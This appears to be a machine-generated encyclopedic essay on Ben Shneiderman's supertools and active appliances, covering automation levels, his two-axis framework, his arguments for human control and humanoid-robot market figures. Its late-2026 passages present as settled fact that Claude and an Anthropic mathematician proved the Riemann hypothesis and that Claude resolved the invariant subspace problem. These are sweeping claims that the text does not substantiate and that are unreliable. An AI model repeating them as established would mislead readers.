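# Supertools and active appliances: Ben Shneiderman's distinction between machines people steer and machines that run on their own

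## What supertools and active appliances are, and where the terms come from

Supertools and active appliances are two kinds of automated machine in the work of Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist. A supertool is a highly automated device or program that extends what a person can do while the person steers it. For example, a phone camera focuses and sets the exposure while its owner aims and shoots. An active appliance, such as a dishwasher or pacemaker, senses and acts by itself to do a fixed task, within settings that people choose. Shneiderman thinks designers should use artificial intelligence (AI) to build supertools and active appliances instead of machines that resemble people.

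Shneiderman is an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland, where he was the founding director of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory from 1983 to 2000. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers they can use well. He is the lead author of a long-running textbook in the field, *Designing the User Interface*. His fullest account of supertools and active appliances is the book *Human-Centered AI*, which Oxford University Press published in 2022.

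### Imitating people or extending them

People who build computers have long disagreed about what the machines are for. Some want computers and robots that see, talk, reason and move as humans do. Others want machines that leave people in charge and make them more capable, as a microscope does for a biologist. The journalist John Markoff has told the history of this split as a contest between artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligence augmentation (IA). Shneiderman called it a 50-year debate in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he drafted in February 2020, and compared it to arguing about iron horses versus horses. He thinks designers can put AI methods inside products that people operate.

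Shneiderman has long criticized machines that imitate people. In *Forbes* in April 1998, under the headline *Why can't a machine be more like a man?*, he dismissed talking cash registers, cars and bank machines, arguing that users do not want "an electronic buddy or a chatty bank." He called Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion the year before, great entertainment and nothing more. His opinion has not softened since. In a passage by the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill, reprinted by FlowingData, he describes the desire for machines that seem human as a "zombie idea" that will not die.

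### Ten levels on a single line

A second habit of thought that Shneiderman wanted to change concerns automation itself, meaning how much of the work a machine does without a person's action. The best-known scale of automation comes from a report on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person at a distance could run a submersible's sensors and mechanical arms, and how much of that job a computer might take over. They were especially interested in supervisory control, in which the computer works alone for short stretches while a person watches and steps in from time to time. Their list of levels, in the summary that later authors usually reproduce, runs as follows:

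1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
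9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

Each step up this list adds automation and reduces human control. The person first stops searching for options, then loses the choice, then the veto, and finally is no longer even told what happened. The list spread well beyond submarines. SAE, the engineering society for the car industry, uses a similar scale for self-driving cars, with six levels from no automation to full autonomy.

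Engineers criticized the list early on. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan himself and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that a machine could do a lot at one stage and little at another. That same year Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman thought the four stages did not go far enough, because they still implied that full automation was the goal. He admits that his own textbook repeated this idea, and his slides for a June 2021 talk, *Human-Centered AI* (2021), show how his view changed. In the textbook's 1986 edition, the advice to designers was to balance automation against human control, as opposite ends of one scale, but by the 2016 edition it was to ensure human control while increasing automation.

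### Two axes instead of one

The February 2020 draft turns that advice into a chart, the two-dimensional framework. One axis measures automation, and the other measures human control, meaning how far a person can set the goal, see what the machine is doing, change it and stop it. Because the axes are separate, a machine can score high on both. Shneiderman's examples fall into four quadrants.

| | Low automation | High automation |
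|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Camera, elevator |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, music box, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Pianos and bicycles stand for activities that people want to do themselves. The draft's other examples are baking and playing with children. People enjoy getting better at these activities, and a machine that took over would spoil that pleasure, although a pianist might well use software for training or review.

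Shneiderman puts airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons in the same quadrant of his chart. He accepts that they have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, so he asks for very careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once they are in use. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are in another quadrant because they do one simple thing and give people little control once they are set.

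Shneiderman places the camera and the elevator where he thinks designers should usually aim. An elevator passenger presses a button, which lights up to confirm the request. A display shows which floor the car has reached, a tone sounds on arrival, and the doors open only at a floor. Software decides which of several cars to send, and triply redundant safety systems keep the car from falling. Firefighters and moving crews have override controls. Shneiderman's case rests on passengers being able to make a request, see that it has registered and follow its progress, though one could object that this is not much control, since they choose a floor but have no say over speed or route. The placements are his judgments, as he gives no units for either axis and leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research.

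The upper right corner of the chart is the goal "often, but not always." Tasks that engineers understand well, such as changing gears in a car, can safely move toward less human control. Complex, poorly understood tasks need plenty of both human control and automation. Shneiderman also shades two edges of the chart as dangerous. One is too much automation, and his example is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The other is too much human control, because people make deadly mistakes. His remedy for those mistakes is the interlock, a built-in block that stops a person or a machine from taking a dangerous action. A self-cleaning oven has an interlock that keeps the door shut above 600°F. Jet airliners have one that prevents the pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground.

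Shneiderman uses pain relief for patients after surgery or in hospice care to show how a single product can take a different form in each quadrant. A morphine drip bag delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. An automatic dispenser could vary the dose by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A third design gives the patient a trigger to squeeze for a dose. It needs an interlock to prevent overdoses, typically a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours.

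In the version he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, and machine learning picks a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease. The device explains why it limits the medicine. Staff in a hospital control center supervise hundreds of dispensers and step in when needed. They also review audit trails, the stored records of what each device did, to investigate failures and near misses.

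This last design scores high on both axes because the patient decides when to ask for relief and the machine decides how much to give. For any single decision, more automation still means less human control, so a patient who no longer sets the dose has less say over it. Sheridan and Verplank's levels apply to one decision at a time, while Shneiderman's chart rates whole products, which explains a good part of the disagreement between them. The chart adds a reason to identify the decisions people care about and leave those to them.

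### Four pairs of metaphors

The framework describes how a machine and its user share the work, but not what the machine is. Shneiderman thinks designers work from a picture of what the machine is. Part 3 of his 2022 book covers these pictures, which he calls design metaphors, and its table of contents lists them in four pairs, one per chapter.

The first pair is intelligent agents and supertools. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) *Book Review* (2022) describes intelligent agents as software that thinks like a human, and supertools as powerful automation that complements and enhances what the user does. The word "agent" now mostly brings to mind AI agents, programs built on a language model that plan and carry out many steps toward a goal a person gives them.

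Shneiderman then contrasts teammates with tele-bots. A machine teammate shares goals with people and coordinates with them as a human colleague would. "Tele-bot" is his own word for a machine that a person operates remotely or through a console, such as a drone or a surgical robot.

The chapter on assured autonomy and control centers covers machines that people cannot steer one by one. Assured autonomy means establishing that a machine will behave acceptably without supervision. Shneiderman prefers to have people supervise such machines from a control center, with displays that make the automation comprehensible, predictable and controllable, and audit trails for when it goes wrong.

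Social robots look human-like and respond to emotion in conversation. HFES reports that Shneiderman sees some value in them as entertainment and perhaps as company for older people, but thinks active appliances, such as thermostats and ovens, are the better model.

Shneiderman developed these terms in steps. In a June 2020 IEEE journal article on AI's "two grand goals", human emulation and useful applications, he drew the same four contrasts using plainer and clumsier names.

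| What he argues against | His alternative in June 2020 | His alternative in the 2022 book |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents | Powerful tools | Supertools |
| Teammates | Tele-operated devices | Tele-bots |
| Autonomous systems, later "assured autonomy" | Supervisory control | Control centers |
| Humanoid robots, later "social robots" | Mechanoid appliances | Active appliances |

"Mechanoid", in contrast to "humanoid", meant an appliance that looks and works like a machine. That October, in a commentary with the same main title as the February draft, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman asked designers to stop portraying intelligent autonomous teammates and instead describe "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices". That phrase combines tools and appliances into one idea, but he separated them again in his June 2021 slides, which had separate headings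 for "supertools", "active appliances", "tele-bots" and "control centers".

The new names shifted the emphasis slightly, from a machine's form ("mechanoid") to its ability to run by itself ("active"). Shneiderman's objection to human-like machines did not change, and the issue is still debated. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that researchers continue to disagree about whether AI should be a teammate or remain a tool. Xu argues that it can be both, provided that people keep the final authority.

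### How supertools differ from active appliances

Shneiderman prefers both supertools and active appliances to intelligent agents and social robots. HFES notes that he favors one option in every pair he presents, and the philosopher Gloria Andrada, in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, groups supertools, tele-bots and active appliances as the things he wants to inspire designers. The University of Maryland's page on his project also lists them together. Readers can easily confuse the categories. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, for example, uses "supertools" for the whole group, including control centers.

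The book does not separate the two terms any more strictly. In the chapter on teammates and tele-bots, which the news site Engadget excerpted in its *Hitting the Books* column, Shneiderman lists cameras, copy machines, cars, dishwashers, pacemakers, and heating and air-conditioning systems. People do not usually call these things teammates, he writes, because they are "supertools or active appliances", but he does not say which are which.

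Shneiderman's June 2021 slides sort the examples, listing digital camera controls, route choices in navigation programs, autocompletion, spelling correction and the Bloomberg Terminal as supertools. The Bloomberg Terminal is a system for financial data with its own keyboard and one or more large screens. Traders arrange its windows side by side so they know where to find each one, and clicking in one window brings up related information in others. According to Shneiderman, more than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year for a terminal. It is a good first example of a supertool because it gathers and arranges an enormous amount of data, while the trader decides what to look at and what to buy.

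The active appliances in the same slides are a coffee maker, a rice cooker, a blender, a dishwasher, a clothes washer and dryer, and the implanted pacemaker. Four months later, in another talk called *Human-Centered AI* (2021), Shneiderman dropped the blender and added a thermostat and a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. He gives no reason for the change, but it makes the group more coherent, since a thermostat and a Roomba both sense their surroundings and respond, which an ordinary blender doesn't do.

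Neither set of slides states a rule for telling the two kinds apart. *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 exchange between Shneiderman and the IBM researcher Michael Muller, is about a different question, whether a chatbot should call itself "I". Shneiderman says it should not, and he wants a firm line between people and machines. Muller is more interested in the unclear cases between the two. The contrast between machines that people control directly and machines that run on their own after someone has set them is therefore an inference from Shneiderman's examples, not a definition he states.

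The examples support the distinction fairly well. In the February 2020 draft, Shneiderman writes that people using dishwashers, clothes washers and ovens choose settings and "then turn control over to sensors and timers." A dishwasher can then finish its cycle with nobody home. People don't use a camera or a Bloomberg Terminal that way. The camera, for example, takes no more pictures once the photographer stops.

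The line between supertools and active appliances is not sharp. Shneiderman praises dishwashers that let their owners stop them to add a plate, and ovens that can switch from baking to broiling halfway through. A car is a supertool on a winding road and closer to an appliance with the cruise control on. The two terms also don't correspond to two quadrants of the chart, because "active appliance" describes how a machine runs, and how much control people keep over it depends on its design. The pacemaker and the dishwasher are both active appliances, but Shneiderman uses the pacemaker as an example of high automation with low human control, and the dishwasher as an example of high automation with high control. The elevator, which carries out a set job after someone presses a button, is in the same quadrant as the camera.

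Shneiderman classes the da Vinci surgical robot as a tele-bot, along with drones and the NASA Mars rovers, though it also resembles a supertool because a surgeon guides its instruments from a console throughout the operation. The rovers can avoid obstacles by themselves, but dozens of operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory control their various systems. Shneiderman acknowledges that the categories overlap, and ends the chapter by saying that well-made tele-bots may be "appreciated by users as supertools." The console or the distance between the operator and the work distinguishes a tele-bot, but a person still steers it, as with a supertool.

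### Automated and autonomous

Writers on this subject use "autonomous" in two senses. In the loose sense, it means running without moment-to-moment input from a person, though a machine that does this is not necessarily autonomous in the stricter sense. Shneiderman often uses the loose sense. He writes "automation/autonomy" as if the two were the same, and he places computer autonomy in the quadrant with the airbag and the pacemaker.

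The strict sense of "autonomous" is narrower. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, calls a system automated, not autonomous, if it follows rules that permit no deviations. An autonomous system must be able to devise and choose among different courses of action to reach a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Board adds that, strictly speaking, no machine or person is autonomous, so it sometimes refers to autonomous capabilities instead.

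That definition names no appliances, but under it dishwashers, pacemakers and most of the other machines on Shneiderman's list are automated, not autonomous. A dishwasher ends its cycle when a timer or sensor meets a condition that an engineer specified. A pacemaker detects the heart's own beats and sends a pulse when its programmed rules call for one, without evaluating whether another treatment would suit the patient better. Xu draws a similar boundary, classing washing machines and elevators as non-AI systems that run on fixed algorithms and serve as tools.

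The two additions of October 2021 are harder to place. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a home and plans its own route chooses among courses of action, in a small way. A thermostat that learns a household's habits changes settings that the household used to choose. Shneiderman still counts both as active appliances. Each has a set job (cleaning a floor, keeping a room warm), and its owner can still stop it. So an appliance can acquire some autonomy in the Board's sense and remain an appliance, as long as people fix its job and the limits it works within.

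## Shneiderman's case for machines that people operate

Shneiderman gives three reasons for keeping people in charge of machines, each based on a difference between people and computers. First, only people and organizations are responsible for what happens. Second, computers have abilities that people lack, and designers waste those abilities when they model a machine on a person. Third, people are the source of new ideas. He sets these out in the book's chapter on teammates and tele-bots, and adds a historical argument that machines imitating people have mostly failed as products, while machines that look and work like machines have done well.

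### Responsibility

Computers, Shneiderman writes, are never liable or accountable for anything. He cites Margaret Boden, a researcher on creativity and AI at the University of Sussex, who put the principle as "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Designers, sellers and operators are responsible, and so are the organizations they work for. In an essay from 2021, Shneiderman connects this to design: people who rely on automation have to be able to anticipate what it will do, because they will answer for the results. The argument has four steps:

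1. When a machine causes harm, somebody must answer for it.
2. A machine cannot, so a person or an organization must.
3. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and influence.
4. Designers should therefore let the responsible people see what a machine is doing and change it.

He does not spell out step 3 in this form, but the argument depends on it.

Most of Shneiderman's examples come from flying. The Mercury astronauts rejected an early capsule that had no window, because they wanted to see out if they ever had to handle re-entry themselves. Neil Armstrong had plenty of automation when he landed on the Moon, but he was in charge. In Shneiderman's words, "The Lunar Module was not his partner." Air Force crews in Nevada operate drones on the other side of the world and suffer psychological trauma much like that of pilots in a war zone. The Air Force began calling these aircraft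 "remotely piloted" to make clear who is responsible for them.

Shneiderman wrote that machines bear no liability in any legal system and that he expected this to continue. As of December 2026 he appears to be right. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they caused, but the idea never became law. The same year Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot, in a publicity event that set no rule about liability. In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid paying for wrong advice about fares that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered Air Canada to pay.

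The law could make machines liable without any change in the machines themselves. Companies aren't people either, but courts hold them liable because legislators and judges decided they should. In maritime law, a creditor can sue a ship. A legislature could likewise let victims sue a robot and require its owner to insure it, though people would still pay the premiums. The moral half of the premise is stronger, since blaming a machine arguably makes sense only if it can understand what it did.

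One gap in the argument is that the person who answers for a machine is often not the person using it. A manufacturer is liable for a defective pacemaker, although the patient controls almost nothing. Dog owners pay for bites they did not choose. Whoever is responsible for a machine has a strong reason to test it, monitor it and be able to stop it, but that may be a company rather than the user. This arrangement suits active appliances well, but it does not show that the user should steer, so the case for supertools needs another argument.

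Human-like machines may also confuse people about who is responsible. Shneiderman cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people can become attached to such robots, misuse them, and expect them to take responsibility. In his mailing-list note *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) highlighted a related result that Myra Cheng and colleagues had just published in *Science*. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. This is evidence that talking to a machine can weaken a person's sense of responsibility. But Cheng and colleagues studied flattery, and a developer could build a human-like chatbot that doesn't flatter.

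### Distinctive capabilities

Shneiderman lists what computers have and people don't: sophisticated algorithms, huge databases, superhuman sensors, displays packed with information, and powerful effectors, which are parts that act on the world, such as motors and grippers. Designers who think of the machine as a teammate tend to reproduce human abilities and neglect the ones that only computers have. One team working on a rescue robot had software interpret the robot's video and send the operators text messages describing what the robot was "seeing", when a photograph would have given them more information faster. Microscopes and bulldozers are useful because they do things that no human assistant could, and Shneiderman wants designers to look for similar abilities in computers.

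Shneiderman thinks a mistaken inference has led many researchers to favor computers that seem human. Clifford Nass and his team at Stanford showed in many experiments that people respond socially to computers designed to seem human, and designers concluded that computers ought to seem human. Shneiderman calls this "Nass's fallacy", because the experiments did not test whether some other design would have worked better. Nass later wrote, with his student Victoria Groom, that "robots fail as teammates."

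The rescue robot is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it is one anecdote with no measurement of how the operators performed. Text can also be more useful than video. Someone supervising twenty robots cannot watch twenty videos, and a message that one robot has found a survivor would direct their attention to the right screen. Sending the picture along with the text is sensible, and it leaves room for some human-like communication.

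The roboticist Angelique Taylor, who reviewed the book for Issues in Science and Technology, objects that some jobs need a robot with a physical body, because robots can do physical tasks that people cannot. Taylor cites the da Vinci surgical robot, which works through smaller incisions than a surgeon's hands would need. But Shneiderman also admires the da Vinci, which has a physical body that looks nothing like a surgeon's.

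Giving a robot a human shape requires a separate justification, and Lemaignan (2026) lists the usual ones. One is efficiency, because robots that do jobs people dislike or employers cannot fill will work in places built for human bodies. Another is generality, since a humanoid could in principle do everything a person does. Both reasons depend on how well the robot performs, so they could be correct for some jobs and wrong for others. A wheeled robot, for example, is a poor choice for a house with stairs.

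Language models are a harder case for Shneiderman, who would expect imitating people to waste what computers can do. Developers first train these models to predict text that people wrote, which is a kind of imitation, and it has produced systems that can write, program and prove theorems, in some cases beyond what any person had managed.

### Creativity

Shneiderman calls human operators "the creative force" in discovery, invention, art and music. He thinks computers do not readily match human passion, empathy, humility or intuition. People also repair their tools, adapt them and tell developers what is wrong with them, so products improve when designers make this possible. He concludes that machines should support human creativity rather than replace it. As evidence, he notes that composers get the credit for music they make with elaborate software, and that scientific papers "are always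 authored by people", however much a telescope or the Large Hadron Collider contributed.

Two mathematical results from the end of 2026 contradict part of this. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof came from work with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*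 (2026).

On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, which are rules for transforming the vectors in a space. The space here is a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every bounded operator on it maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

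Much of the Riemann proof fits the idea of a supertool, with a mathematician steering and a machine greatly extending what that mathematician could do. The invariant subspace paper fits it badly because the central idea came from the machine, although people built the model and checked the result. Shneiderman's statement about authorship is no longer true, and neither is the broader claim, at least in mathematics, that people supply the ideas. In his 2021 essay, he went further and urged readers to reject the notion that autonomous machines could exceed human creativity in any meaningful sense, a position that is now difficult to defend.

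Shneiderman can still argue that people supply the purposes. In March 2026 he wrote to the information scientist Chirag Shah that people have goals, intentions and desires, whereas AI is "just a tool (or a supertool)." A person still has to care whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. This is a weaker claim than calling people the creative force, because it allows for a machine to produce the ideas once someone has picked the problem. Shah liked the word "supertool" but thought that "just a tool" understated the stakes. He thinks that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what their users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn and blur who deserves the credit.

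Since 2023 *Nature* and many other journals have refused to list AI programs as authors, on the grounds that a program cannot take responsibility for the work. Shneiderman makes the same argument from responsibility. The rule is not good evidence about whether machines can be creative, because a journal could accept that a machine had every idea in a paper and still require a person to vouch for it.

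### Machines that stopped imitating bodies

Shneiderman takes his historical argument from Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford argued that inventors make progress once they stop imitating living bodies, and he called the habit of imitating them "the obstacle of animism". One of his examples is Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century French inventor who built a mechanical duck that appeared to eat and digest its food. Vaucanson also designed an automatic loom, which, unlike the duck, mattered to later engineers.

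Laundry is an example of why this might be a general pattern. A humanoid robot washing clothes would rub shirts against a washboard at roughly the speed of a person. The inventors of the washing machine instead asked what removes dirt from cloth. A washing machine tumbles the whole load in a drum, heats its own water and then spins the clothes at a thousand or more revolutions a minute, which no pair of arms could do.

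Shneiderman draws on a commercial history with many failures. Some banks gave their early cash machines personalities, such as Tillie the All-Time Teller, but customers came to prefer a plain screen and keypad. In 1993 the US Postal Service cancelled the Postal Buddy, a kiosk that sold stamps and accepted changes of address. Microsoft added Clippy, an animated paper clip that offered unsolicited help, to Office in 1997, switched it off by default four years later and eventually removed it. Honda exhibited Asimo, a child-sized walking robot, for about two decades without putting it on general sale. Jibo, a talking home robot, reached buyers in 2017 at around $900, and its maker closed the following year.

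In his 2019 essay *What AI researchers can learn from alchemy and astrology*, Shneiderman compared the builders of such machines to alchemists, who won princely funding for grand goals while progress in chemistry was delayed. He wrote that Asimo, Sophia and the animated web newsreader Ananova had "little commercial future." Meanwhile, search engines, shopping sites and phone apps had made their owners some of the largest companies in the world. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) adds an example from robotics. Boston Dynamics spent years on humanoids, but the commercial product it had just released, Stretch, is a box-moving machine that looks nothing like a warehouse worker.

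A list of failures does not show what caused them, though. Clippy interrupted people and guessed badly at what they wanted, and a plain text box that did the same would also have annoyed them. Jibo cost far more than a smart speaker and did less. The list also omits failed machines that did not resemble people. For example, the companies Seven Dreamers and FoldiMate developed cabinet-shaped appliances for folding clothes, and both went out of business.

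The largest exception to the pattern is the chatbot. In 2021 Shneiderman acknowledged that voice interfaces were the only human-like design that had succeeded with consumers. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have started using ChatGPT and its competitors, which converse in the first person. Many of them might prefer the visible menus and sliders that he recommends, but the market record is no longer evidence that people reject machines that talk like people, so what remains of Mumford's argument is about machines with human-like bodies.

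### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Even there the record is changing. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, six times as many as the year before, for revenue of about $440 million (CGTN, 2026). For the same year, Omdia expected about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026), while Wang, of the firm Interact Analysis, puts production above 20,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 alone, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

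Humanoids do have buyers, but how those buyers use them is more favorable to Shneiderman. IDC (2026) found that over 85% of the 2025 robots went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Wang estimates that only about 10% of the year's production went into real-world applications, mostly small trials. Fortune (2026) reports that many of the Chinese orders came from state-owned enterprises, which makes those orders a poor measure of ordinary demand. Outside China, Apptronik, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped only tens of units, according to IDC data reported by IT Brief Australia.

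Analysts disagree about how much this changed in 2026. Counterpoint Research attributes more than 60% of first-half shipments to entertainment, research and the production of training data. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* quotes another firm, Smart Analytics Global, which says that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. The two firms probably define their categories differently, since a robot that greets shoppers could count as commercial or as entertainment. Counterpoint's finer breakdown, reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics, or about 4,000 of the just over 22,000 robots shipped in those six months. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places.

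Machines of other shapes are still far more common than humanoid robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use. More than 600,000 were installed in 2025, over thirty for every humanoid that IDC counted that year. By Shneiderman's figures, subscriptions to the Bloomberg Terminal bring in about $6 billion a year, more than thirteen times the revenue from all humanoid robots in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called the present "the age of humanoid theater" at a Stanford conference.

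The next few years will be a better test, because companies now plan to use humanoids for ordinary work. The logistics company GXO wants to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test in which Figure's robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior.

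Buyers would return a washing machine that finished 56% of its loads. But no appliance does these chores, and the folding machines that might have done one of them failed commercially. Specialized machines have taken over the household jobs that suit them, and the remaining work is varied and irregular. If humanoids succeed anywhere in the home, it will probably be at that work.

### What the case can lose

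Shneiderman's case does not depend much on the commercial argument, because some of his objections apply even to robots that work perfectly. In the 2021 essay he considers a robot that clears the dinner table for an older person and carries the plates to the dishwasher. He would rather build a small dishwasher into or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in and keep managing without help. He thinks the robot erodes human agency, and that objection would still apply if the robot sold well. Someone too frail to lift a plate might reasonably choose the robot anyway.

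Shneiderman can also concede that machines have original ideas. People would still enjoy making discoveries, as they enjoy playing the piano. In his March 2026 note he stresses the pleasure of learning, and machines that prove theorems will not take that pleasure away. But this argument supports human control only over activities that people value for their own sake, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug cares mostly that it is found, whether by a person or a machine.

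The premise about capabilities still holds as advice to choose whichever design works best, but it is no longer a reason to choose tools in every case. Following that advice would mean choosing a humanoid if it folded towels better than any appliance, or an AI agent if it did a job better without a person steering it.

Shneiderman's case depends on the premise that only people and organizations can be responsible for harm. As long as that is true, they need some way to check and stop a machine, however intelligent it is and whatever it looks like. If a machine could answer for its own actions, the remaining reasons for human control would be better performance and the user's enjoyment, and neither would justify it for a chore that the machine does better on its own.

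## The design rules for each kind of machine

The people responsible for a machine need some way to check and stop it, and the best way depends on whether anyone is steering it. Shneiderman asks for controls that are easy to follow and to change on machines that people steer, such as a phone camera, which can show its user the picture before every shot. He asks for testing, safeguards and records for machines that act by themselves, such as a dishwasher, which has to work properly while its owner is asleep.

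Shneiderman does not assign these rules to supertools and active appliances by name. The rules about controls come from his long work on user interfaces, and he wrote the rules about testing and monitoring with airbags, pacemakers and other very fast machines in mind. The two sets of rules overlap in practice, because someone has to choose the settings for every appliance, and even a supertool such as a camera does many things automatically.

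### Comprehensible, predictable and controllable

Shneiderman wants machines to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. The phrase dates from the 1990s, when he used it in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* to argue against software agents that guess what their users want.

A machine is comprehensible if people understand what their actions will do, even if they know nothing about the mechanism. Turning a car's ignition key sets off complex algorithms in the engine-control computer, but the driver only has to know that turning the key starts the engine. A machine is predictable if the same action has the same result each time. Shneiderman's counterexample is software that changes its menus as the user gets faster. Even if the new menu is better, the user has to stop and work out what happened, and may worry about what will change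 next. A machine is controllable if people start the actions themselves and can change course or undo what they did.

In his February 2020 draft, Shneiderman turned this standard into six rules. He called them the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire. He does not match his elevator example to the list item by item, but it fits closely:

1. Consistent interfaces let users form, express and revise their intent. The hall panel has the same up and down buttons on every floor, and a passenger who has chosen a floor can press another one on the way.
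2. Users can always see the objects and actions that matter to them. The floor buttons and the position of the car are both on display.
3. Actions are rapid, incremental and reversible. Pressing a button takes a moment, and a passenger who gets out on the wrong floor can ride back.
4. Feedback acknowledges each action. The button lights up.
5. Progress indicators show status. The floor number changes as the car moves, so people can judge how long they will have to wait.
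6. Completion reports confirm that the machine has finished. A tone sounds and the door opens.

The rules about display and reversible actions come almost unchanged from direct manipulation, the interface style Shneiderman defended in the 1990s. In direct manipulation, people act on visible objects and see the result immediately, as when they drag a file into a folder. But an elevator might take a minute to arrive, and meanwhile passengers can't tell whether it is working on their request unless it gives some sign. Feedback, progress indicators and completion reports provide that sign, so they matter more as machines take over more of the work.

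Elevators do worst on reversibility. Many have no way to cancel a floor pressed by mistake, so the car stops there anyway. In some newer buildings, passengers enter their floor on a keypad in the lobby, and software assigns each person to a car. This can move crowds faster, but the cars usually have no floor buttons, so passengers who change their minds must get out and start again. Shneiderman accepts that designers will have to make such tradeoffs.

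Large technology companies give their designers similar advice, though Shneiderman disputes parts of it. Apple's guidelines put people, not apps, in control. Microsoft has 18 guidelines for AI products, covering first use, normal use, mistakes and changes over time. Google's guidebook, in the version he quotes, tells designers to consider whether AI should automate a task or help a person do it, which he regards as a false choice. He also objects to IBM's suggestion that a system should "endear itself to the user."

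These rules are based mostly on practical experience. In the 1990s Shneiderman and his colleagues built programs that let people use sliders and buttons to search for homes and films, and users found information faster this way than with queries in ordinary language. Computers then understood ordinary language poorly, so the result might not hold against today's language models.

### Testing, interlocks and records

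The user of a machine that acts by itself may not notice a mistake in time, so Shneiderman wants such machines to be carefully designed and tested, then monitored once they are in use at scale. Tests can miss rare faults that appear often when many devices are running. If a fault occurs on average once per million hours of use, a trial of 100 devices for 1,000 hours each has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. With a million devices running, the fault would occur about once an hour.

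Monitoring also detects changes in the world. Google Flu Trends predicted flu outbreaks from Google searches. It did well at first but then failed because its programmers had not anticipated how much search algorithms and people's behavior would change. Google eventually withdrew it.

Some interlocks restrain people, such as breathalyzers that keep a drunk driver from starting a car, or train control systems that prevent engineers from speeding through curves. Others restrain the machine, such as software range checks that reject inputs or results outside acceptable limits. Shneiderman admits that a badly designed interlock can be annoying, and mentions cars that lock their doors too often.

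A harder problem is that an interlock cannot detect why someone wants to break the rule. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) asks, without answering, whether cars should prevent drivers from going more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. This would save many lives, but it would also stop a parent from driving that fast to get an injured child to the hospital.

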